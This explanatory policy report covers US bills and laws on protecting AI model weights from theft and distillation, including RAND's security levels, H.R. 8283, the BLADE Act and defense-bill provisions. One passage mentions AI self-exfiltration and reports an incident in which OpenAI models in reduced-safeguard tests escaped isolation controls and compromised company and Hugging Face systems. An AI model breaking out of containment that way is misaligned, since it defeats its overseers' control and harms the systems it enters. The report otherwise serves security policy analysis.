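# National Security Framing and Bipartisan Support for AI Model Weight Security Legislation

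## What model weights are, how they can be stolen and how a law can protect them

Protecting advanced AI models from theft by China and other foreign states is one of the few AI policy goals in the United States that draws support from both parties. Lawmakers who oppose most other rules for AI developers have also backed it. But the measures differ a good deal. Some set requirements for American companies, others punish foreign ones, and many only direct a government agency to study the problem or publish advice. A vote for one kind is weak evidence of support for another, so it helps to be specific about what could be stolen, how, and what a law could do about it.

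### What a thief gets

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve its output. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the file, knows how the model's parts fit together and owns or rents suitable computers can run it.

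Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the copy. Much of the later debate takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). The report cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one.

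Theft also ends the developer's control over how the stolen copy is used. When people use a model through a website or programming interface, their requests go to the developer's servers, where the developer can screen them, keep records and close accounts. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines avoids the screening and can train the refusals away. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, the thief would then be likely to redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people running stolen copies would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give known companies a reason for caution.

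A developer also cannot recall stolen weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading across borders irreversibly, and the same is true of weights that a thief releases. The largest models are a partial exception. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in its report on openly available weights that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, which can be sent takedown requests. Such requests would do little to stop a government that runs stolen weights in its own data centers.

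RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A leak is different from a theft, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the argument for legislation rests on what foreign intelligence services could do and would want to do, and hardly at all on known thefts.

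### Four different losses

Weight theft, in the strict sense, is the unauthorized copying of model weights. RAND listed 38 ways to do this, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribing employees, compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts broadly agreed that insiders who misuse their authorized access are a significant source of risk.

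The size of the file helps the defender. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take up terabytes, and most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file. But a server that answers customers has to send data out all day, and an intruder could hide fragments of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers, and aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has built a prototype of a similar check and describes it in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

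Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, without taking its weights. As The Next Web explains, a distiller sends carefully chosen questions to a frontier model, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model on them. Researchers often use the technique legitimately, but lawmakers usually call it model extraction when it is done without permission and on a large scale. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, and described how they used resellers and proxies to get around American companies' restrictions on customer location.

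RAND's 2024 list of routes to a model includes distillation, and politicians often call it theft. The difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights still matters for legislation. A distiller uses ordinary access to the model and gets an approximation of it, so better protection of the stored weights does not stop distillation. The defenses are account checks, limits on use and the detection of suspicious patterns.

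A third kind of loss concerns design secrets, the methods and know-how that make a model good or cheap to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted RAND's framework to these secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and found them harder to guard than weights, because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight, which at the higher levels of protection interferes with ordinary research, remote work and travel.

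Finally, an AI model could copy its own weights out of its developer's control, which is called self-exfiltration. This could happen without a foreign government's involvement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a related incident. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an intrusion is not self-exfiltration, but it involves some of the same skills.

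### Attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation, and defined five security levels, each named for the class it should withstand. The table follows the plain-language descriptions of these levels in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

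| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, of moderate effort or without a particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

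RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to rate how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. It rated eight methods as feasible for states but infeasible for the three weaker classes. The scores are a rough average of opinion, and the experts agreed far more about criminals than about states. The estimates for states are therefore the least certain, although the case for legislation depends on them most. The estimates may also become outdated quickly. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported an intrusion under a bug-hunting program, and AI tools of this kind may let a modest attacker do what RAND expected only of a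 stronger one.

The best recent evidence on developers' security is a Financial Times story of December 4, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about method, but Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques, and that no frontier developer met the bar of protecting against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised protection against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

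Moving up to a higher security level is slow and costly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, that companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their research. The top level resembles classified work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on government rules for secure rooms, shielded enclosures and classified systems, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

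Anthropic's own documents show that AI companies may need strong security before they can build it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams, which the company considers plausible as early as 2027. Yet in May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, although by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon. The company also says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. A company in that position has a commercial reason to wait for its competitors, which is the usual economic argument for a rule that binds all of them.

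### Five legal tools

Congress can respond with at least five tools, and the burden of each falls on somebody different.

The mildest form of legal protection is guidance. Congress orders an agency to study the threat and write advice, which companies may ignore. For example, section 6601 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile foreign governments and those who act for them (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

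Conditions in government contracts have more force, but they bind only companies that want the contract. Section 1513 of the same law directs the development of physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems that the Defense Department buys, but these would not apply to a developer that sells nothing to the department.

Export controls require American companies to get a license before sending certain goods or information abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Export controls mainly govern sales and transfers that the owner chooses to make, since a thief would not apply for a license.

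Sanctions penalize the foreign thief, for instance by cutting a company off from American business. H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced unanimously in 2026, would create a public list of companies that extract American models. It would not require American developers to do anything new to protect themselves. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but objects that the listings would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures, without independent checks.

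A security mandate, or general duty on developers, is the only one of the five that would require every large developer to protect its weights, whether or not it sells to the government. Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. California's SB 53 comes close at the state level. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but each company writes its own. Some developers have asked for federal rules. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) treats the unauthorized removal of weights as a critical safety incident. Passing a mandate would not be enough, however. RAND studied how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators enforce security standards and found that a working regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear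 requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties.

### Riding on the defense bill

Sections 6601 and 1513 became law as parts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. An ordinary bill must pass committee and a floor vote in both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Most bills fail. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach other proposals to it.

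The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each draft a version of the annual defense authorization act, and members offer amendments in committee and on the floor. Negotiators then settle on a common text and may add whole bills from other committees. Each chamber votes on that text as a package before it goes to the president. The fiscal 2026 act covers the security of AI models, commercial spyware, the mental health of military hackers and whether recruiting contractors may rate news outlets. It does not renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberthreats, and that law expired on January 30, 2026.

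A senator who voted for the final act voted for hundreds of provisions and may never have read the one on AI theft. Sponsorship, committee votes and votes on separate bills are better evidence of a member's views on weight security.

### The terms of the dispute

National security framing means presenting a measure mainly as a defense against foreign adversaries. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese AI models (2026) is a clear example. Its foreword compares these models to the equipment of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecommunications firms whose products spread through American networks because they were cheap, and later cost billions of dollars to remove. One could also describe the models as a problem of price competition or consumer safety. Weight security, too, could be treated as a matter of trade secrets, crime or keeping control over AI systems. The framing affects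 which legal measures seem appropriate, such as sanctions if the concern is foreign theft or security requirements if it is company carelessness.

An accelerationist prioritizes fast AI development and opposes binding safety rules on developers. Opponents often apply the label, and not everyone who receives it accepts it. Durability refers to whether a rule stays in force, is enforced and survives a change of government. Within months, the diffusion rule had proved not to be durable.

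Supporters and critics of the national security framing disagree on three points that evidence can help to settle. Supporters hold that the threat from China unites the parties and their voters, but agreement on sanctions or agency advice may not extend to imposing duties on American companies. Supporters also expect rules with a security rationale to last, but a rule that depends on one administration's view of China could lapse when that administration ends. Critics suspect that a law written against foreign spies will leave out other ways of losing control of a model, such as theft by employees with no foreign ties or by ordinary criminals, or a model copying itself.

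## The bills and laws on theft of AI models, and who backed them

The first two federal proposals on AI model theft came in 2024 and would have imposed new requirements on American companies. Both had sponsors from both parties, but neither became law. Most bills on model theft since then would punish foreign companies or assign new work to a federal agency.

### Two attempts in 2024

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act, short for Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports. Another Republican, John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, joined him. The Commerce Department already restricted exports of advanced chips, but its power over AI models was less certain, especially over models that anyone can download. The bill would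 have let the department require a license before an American company exported an AI system that could threaten national security, and restrict Americans from helping foreigners build such systems.

McCaul's committee approved the bill overwhelmingly later that month. Supporters of open models worried that a future administration could use it to stop companies from publishing weights. The full House never voted on the bill, and it expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025. Later that month the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule under the department's existing powers. Controls on exporting weights therefore went ahead without express backing from Congress, and the next administration did not need a vote in Congress to drop them.

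A plan led by Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, went much further. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, Democrat Jack Reed, Republican Jerry Moran and independent Angus King, published a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI. They worried mainly that a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out a major cyberattack. The framework covered only very large models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only if they were general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering. Developers would have had to notify the government, build in safeguards and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft. A government body would have reviewed the models before release.

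On December 19, 2024 the same four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan turned the plan into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. That Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate.

These failures are weak evidence about what Congress will accept. Two weeks was too little time to pass Romney's bill. Still, the distillation bills of 2026 did not take up its central idea, a security duty on every developer of a sufficiently large model.

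### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI contractors

A narrower security requirement did become law, in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has happened through that yearly bill. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the House passed the fiscal 2026 act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. Those votes were on the whole $900.6 billion package.

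Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, gives the Secretary of Defense two jobs. The first is to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, compromised suppliers, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. Where feasible, the department should build on advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and on the existing cybersecurity certification scheme for defense contractors.

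The second job is to make contractors follow the framework, by amending the department's procurement rules or by similar means. The requirement covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system for the department under a contract or other agreement. It applies to the system's weights, source code and training data, and to the methods used to develop it.

The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the strongest attackers. At its most demanding, it would require contractors to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence and military command. On a plain reading, though, a company could meet this standard for the system it sells to the Pentagon and leave a more advanced, unreleased model less well protected.

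Congress also required the security requirements to be narrowly tailored to the contractor's task, since hosting a model is different from training one. The Secretary must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment, and the result could depend on who does the weighing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to lean towards speed. They cite an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was the greater risk. The memo was about adopting AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how he will treat contractors' security.

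The law required the Secretary to update the congressional defense committees on progress within 180 days, a deadline that Basumallik and colleagues calculate as June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the committees received the update. The law does not require it to be published, and Basumallik and colleagues urged Congress in July to scrutinize it but did not report that it had arrived.

The section sets no deadline for the framework itself or for the change in procurement rules, so a missed or late update would matter more. The framework must include a plan with timelines and milestones, but the department will write that plan itself. Nearly a year after the section became law, its text still gives no date by which any contractor must comply.

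### How the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would work

In 2026 members of Congress took up distillation. On April 15 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, with Moolenaar as his only original cosponsor. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described it as a call by House Republicans for sanctions. One week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0, with no Democrat voting against it, according to the legislative tracker CongressDocket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

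Much depends on the bill's definition of a model extraction attack. In the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the term means extracting the capabilities of a closed American model without permission, in order to build or improve another model. The user must also have done at least one of three things:

- got around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
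- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials; or
- broken terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

Few distillers announce what they are doing, so officials could infer the purpose from circumstantial evidence, such as the volume and timing of the questions, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule.

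The bill covers only foreign people and companies, so it would not apply to an American company that distilled a rival's model. China and Russia count as countries of concern from the start, and the Secretary of State could add others from an existing export control list. A separate clause covers any foreign person who attempts extraction, wherever that person lives.

Despite its title, the bill probably does not cover the theft of weights by hacking. Its opening statement of policy mentions weights, but the definition concerns querying the model, which someone copying a file from a server does not need to do.

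Once the bill became law, the government would take these steps:

1. Within 180 days, the Secretary of State would assess, together with the agencies that review export licenses, which foreign entities had extracted American models and which had sold them access through fraudulent accounts. The assessment would also cover their methods, any help from foreign governments, the number of attempts in the previous two years and the economic and security damage.
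2. The State Department would publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List on its website, naming those who had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. It could not reveal a developer's confidential information without permission.
3. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress and publish advice on how to detect, prevent and respond to extraction. It would update the report to Congress each year for three years.
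4. Also within 210 days, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers, and companies linked to them by at least 50 percent ownership, to the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that Americans generally may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a license.
5. The President could freeze the attackers' property in the United States and ban transactions with them, under a 1977 law on emergency economic powers. Sales of food and medicine, humanitarian aid and American intelligence work would be exempt.

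The original bill requires officials to investigate, publish a list and hold a vote, but leaves the penalties to their judgment. The committee could vote against a listing, and the President could choose to do nothing. The mandatory vote covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, though the President could also impose sanctions for earlier ones. A company that had already extracted what it wanted and stopped before then would still appear in the assessment, but would not automatically face a vote.

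American developers would only supply evidence and receive advice. They could choose whether to share information about attacks with the Commerce Department through a confidential channel and whether to be consulted for the assessment.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the amended bill, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), found that it would impose a mandate on the private sector. Americans who do business with sanctioned parties would have to end some transactions, block assets and report on foreign dealings. The office expects this to affect few people and to cost far less than $214 million a year, the level above which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as significant. The government would spend about $35 million through 2031, including pay for the equivalent of five full-time employees, a small team for tracing disguised accounts back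 to foreign companies.

The Congressional Budget Office also wrote that foreign entities that illicitly access American models "would be subject to" export controls and sanctions, which is firmer wording than the bill's original text. The committee may have made the penalties mandatory, or the office may simply have been summarizing.

### Endorsements and requested changes

FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors tough policies towards China, endorsed the bill on June 30. The group argues in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that distillation gives Chinese companies a way around chip export controls, because a company that copies an American model needs less computing power, and that penalties would make copying cost more than it is worth. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on how much the penalized company relies on American suppliers,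 banks and customers. A company that was already cut off from American chips and sold mainly in China would have less to lose.

Maldonado, who supports the bill overall, asked for four changes. The first concerns the third item in the definition, breach of terms of service. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. Maldonado would require intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

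The text supports this objection. Any one of the three conditions is enough, so a student in Toronto who broke a provider's terms by training a small model on its chatbot's answers could meet the definition without lying to anyone. Officials would be unlikely to sanction the student, but the bill would leave that to their discretion. The bill would also let a company change who counts as an attacker by rewriting its terms.

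The second change would require the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, even when the sources stay classified. The third would add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bill already excludes training that the model's owner permits, but that exclusion doesn't protect researchers whose work the owner opposes.

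Finally, Maldonado wants the government to explain how its own AI development fits the bill's standards. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and research Maldonado cites found that commercial models refuse up to 98 percent of certain military requests. The department may therefore be tempted to train models that avoid those refusals. Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model is very different from fraudulent extraction, and asks Congress only to spell out the difference.

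### The BLADE Act in the Senate

On July 22, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling one of Anthropic's models to build its own Kimi K3. Two weeks later, four senators introduced the Senate version, the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act, S. 5252.

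GovInfo's official record, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Its original sponsors were Republicans Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. Republican David McCormick and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen signed on two days later, giving the bill three sponsors from each party. Scott chairs the committee and Kim is the senior Democrat on its national security subcommittee, so the bill had influential supporters there from the start. *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026), from Kim's office, presents it as a continuation of his work on tighter export controls for chipmaking equipment.

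The BLADE Act uses the same basic method as H.R. 8283. The government would assess who is extracting American models, publish a list, advise developers and penalize the foreign companies involved. The Commerce Department would run the assessment and keep the list, while the original House bill gives both tasks to the State Department. Participation would again be voluntary for developers.

Accounts differ on whether the penalties would be mandatory. Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) states that the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions. *BLADE Act*, a summary by the legislative tracking service PolicyRisk, describes a stricter bill. The Commerce Department would have to add the companies it identifies to the Entity List within 210 days, and the President would have to block their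 property unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. If this summary is right, the Senate bill would make it considerably harder for an administration to ignore a finding, for instance during trade talks with China. PolicyRisk lists no votes on the bill.

### Sharing information and writing standards

Two other bipartisan proposals from 2026 would help American companies defend themselves. On July 23 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they share information about threats and coordinate defenses in good faith. Price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct would remain illegal. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead the House counterpart.

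*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks, includes statements of support from an unusual mix of people: a Google executive, staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation and America First Policy Institute, and the heads of Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign for stronger AI rules. The bill would let companies cooperate to address not only foreign theft but also AI-enabled weapons and the loss of control over an AI system. Its broad support is easy to understand, since it gives companies a legal protection they want and requires nothing of them in return.

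*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 22, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, sponsored by Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and Whitesides. The bill would require NIST to define a distillation attack, distinguish it from the normal exchange of ideas and models between researchers, and write voluntary standards for preventing it. It covers attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the director of NIST could designate others. It would also set up a roundtable of government and industry on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

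Harrigan told Johnson he believes that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10 percent of their cost, and saving its money to overtake the United States if the American market falters. He offered no evidence for this theory in the interview. Whitesides gave a different reason, saying that every month in which the United States prevents theft is a month to build safeguards for AI. The two sponsors support the same bill but may disagree about how to use the time gained.

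### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Members also tried to attach measures to the next defense act. In June 2026 Harrigan filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. It would direct the Defense Department to prepare for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields. Three of the department's new tasks would concern theft:

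- prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems, and the core insights behind them, from nation-states and other well-resourced adversaries;
- define which AI capabilities would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them, and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrets;
- assess the value of a central, highly secure government project to develop such systems, including its defenses against Chinese espionage.

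The last two could eventually lead to heavy obligations. The rules on nuclear secrets restrict who may hold certain information and whom they may tell, and a central government project could change the role of private developers altogether. But the amendment would only require the department to study these options and report to Congress, so a company could support it without accepting any particular rule.

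Huizenga filed a separate *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would insert all of H.R. 8283 into the defense bill. It is unclear whether the House adopted either amendment. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Defense Department.

Senate leaders planned to include three measures aimed at China's access to AI chips in a package of changes to the Senate bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the push for them in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support. One, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their AI chips abroad.

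The defense bill was a less reliable vehicle than usual for AI provisions. On July 14 Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because of the war in Iran and the cost of the package. The House passed its version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted no, again citing the war. The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contested bill on voter identification, before sending the package to the Senate. Democrats could therefore vote against the bill even if they agreed with all of its AI provisions.

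The Senate had evidently not passed its own version by October 15, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. The two chambers appear not to have published a final text by early December. Negotiators could still drop any of the provisions or add a bill such as the BLADE Act.

### Who would have to do what

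The table lists the main federal measures since 2024 on the theft and security of AI models. It leaves out bills that would regulate frontier AI more generally, except the Romney plan, which included security standards. It lists no individual sponsors for the sections of the defense act because Congress passed them as part of a larger text.

| Measure | Sponsors | Tool | Who bears the duty | Status in December 2026 |
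|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | McCaul, Moolenaar (R); Krishnamoorthi, Wild (D) | Export controls | Americans who export AI systems or help foreigners build them | Approved in committee; expired January 2025 |
| Romney framework and bill (2024) | Romney, Moran (R); Reed, Hassan (D); King (independent) | Security standards, safeguards and government review | Developers of the largest models | Expired January 2025 |
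| H.R. 3919 (2025) | LaHood, Moolenaar (R); Krishnamoorthi, Gottheimer (D) | Guidance | National Security Agency | Not enacted separately; Section 6601 gives the agency a similar task |
| Section 6601, fiscal 2026 defense act | Part of a larger act | Guidance | National Security Agency | Law since December 2025 |
| Section 1513, fiscal 2026 defense act | Part of a larger act | Contract conditions | Defense Department, then its AI contractors | Law since December 2025; no deadline for contractors |
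| H.R. 8283 (2026) | Huizenga, Moolenaar (R) | Public list, export controls, sanctions | Federal agencies; penalties fall on foreign companies | Approved in committee 43–0; no floor vote recorded; filed as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| Harrigan amendment, fiscal 2027 defense bill | Harrigan (R) | Studies and planning | Defense Department | Filed June 2026; adoption unclear |
| Antitrust protection bill (2026) | Senate: Banks (R), Schiff (D); House: Latta (R), Whitesides (D) | Legal protection for sharing information | Nobody; companies choose whether to take part | Introduced |
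| BLADE Act, S. 5252 (2026) | Hagerty, Scott, McCormick (R); Kim, Cortez Masto, Shaheen (D) | Public list, export controls, sanctions | Federal agencies; penalties fall on foreign companies | In the Senate Banking Committee; no vote recorded |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (2026) | Harrigan (R), Whitesides (D) | Voluntary standards | NIST | Announced October 2026 |

Three of these ten measures would put substantial obligations on American AI developers. The ENFORCE Act would have limited their exports but required no security measures. Section 1513 applies only to companies that supply AI to the Defense Department. Only the Romney plan would have imposed security standards on all developers of the largest models. Its five sponsors are the clearest evidence of bipartisan support for a general security mandate, but Congress never voted on the plan.

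The strongest recorded vote, 43 to 0, was for a bill that penalizes foreign companies. The vote is good evidence that both parties will support sanctions for distillation, at least in a foreign affairs committee. Committees that oversee commerce and technology would probably have a say in a bill requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to isolate its networks or screen its staff, and the developers would have more reason to lobby.

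Both parties have, however, been willing to impose burdens on American companies to secure chips. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their products abroad, advanced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee with bipartisan support, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. A chip maker that loses sales to China under such rules has a reason to object. AI developers already have a commercial interest in protecting their weights from theft, so a security mandate might cause less conflict between them and Congress, despite its costs.

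## The case for treating weight security as a national security matter

AI developers already have a commercial reason to keep their weights secret, since a rival with a copy could sell the same service. Those who treat weight security as a national security matter argue that this motive is too weak, because a theft would also harm people with no stake in the company. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) take this view most directly in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, where they urge Washington to accept responsibility for the security of the leading labs and stop treating it as a private business decision.

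The leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, made similar statements in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office. Moolenaar called AI a strategic asset, and Krishnamoorthi predicted that the race to develop and safeguard it would shape the balance of global power for decades. Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Senate version of the bill. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from his office, Kelly argued that defense, intelligence and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on AI, so insecure AI exposes the whole country. FDD Action puts more emphasis on China. Its head of government relations, Connor Pfeiffer, describes an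 AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party and wants to keep American technology out of China's military and security services.

### Who pays and who loses

Companies tend to spend too little on preventing losses that fall on other people, a standard point in economics that an example with invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a developer could spend $500 million on defenses that lower the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion in lost business, the defenses save it $300 million on average, so it has no commercial reason to buy them. If the same theft would also cost the rest of the country $10 billion, the defenses are worth $1.3 billion to the country as a whole.

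A large share of the harm from stolen model weights could fall on people outside the company that developed them. The company still has its own copy and its customers, and will probably replace the model within a year or so. A foreign military could start using the stolen copy at once, without the developer's safeguards. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models pose the greatest risk because they are the most advanced and could strengthen China's military and economy.

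Competition makes the problem worse because strong security slows research. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of a race to the bottom on security standards. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need much larger investments, starting immediately. A company would also have to pay for this security before it had built, let alone sold, the models that needed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he complained that companies expecting to build the most powerful weapon in American history compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of major defense projects.

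There is also some evidence that private and national interests diverge in practice. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms sell AI training data to Chinese labs, which use it to build their own models. These voluntary sales make money for the seller even if they help a foreign competitor catch up. Dagher wants the government to use existing law to stop them.

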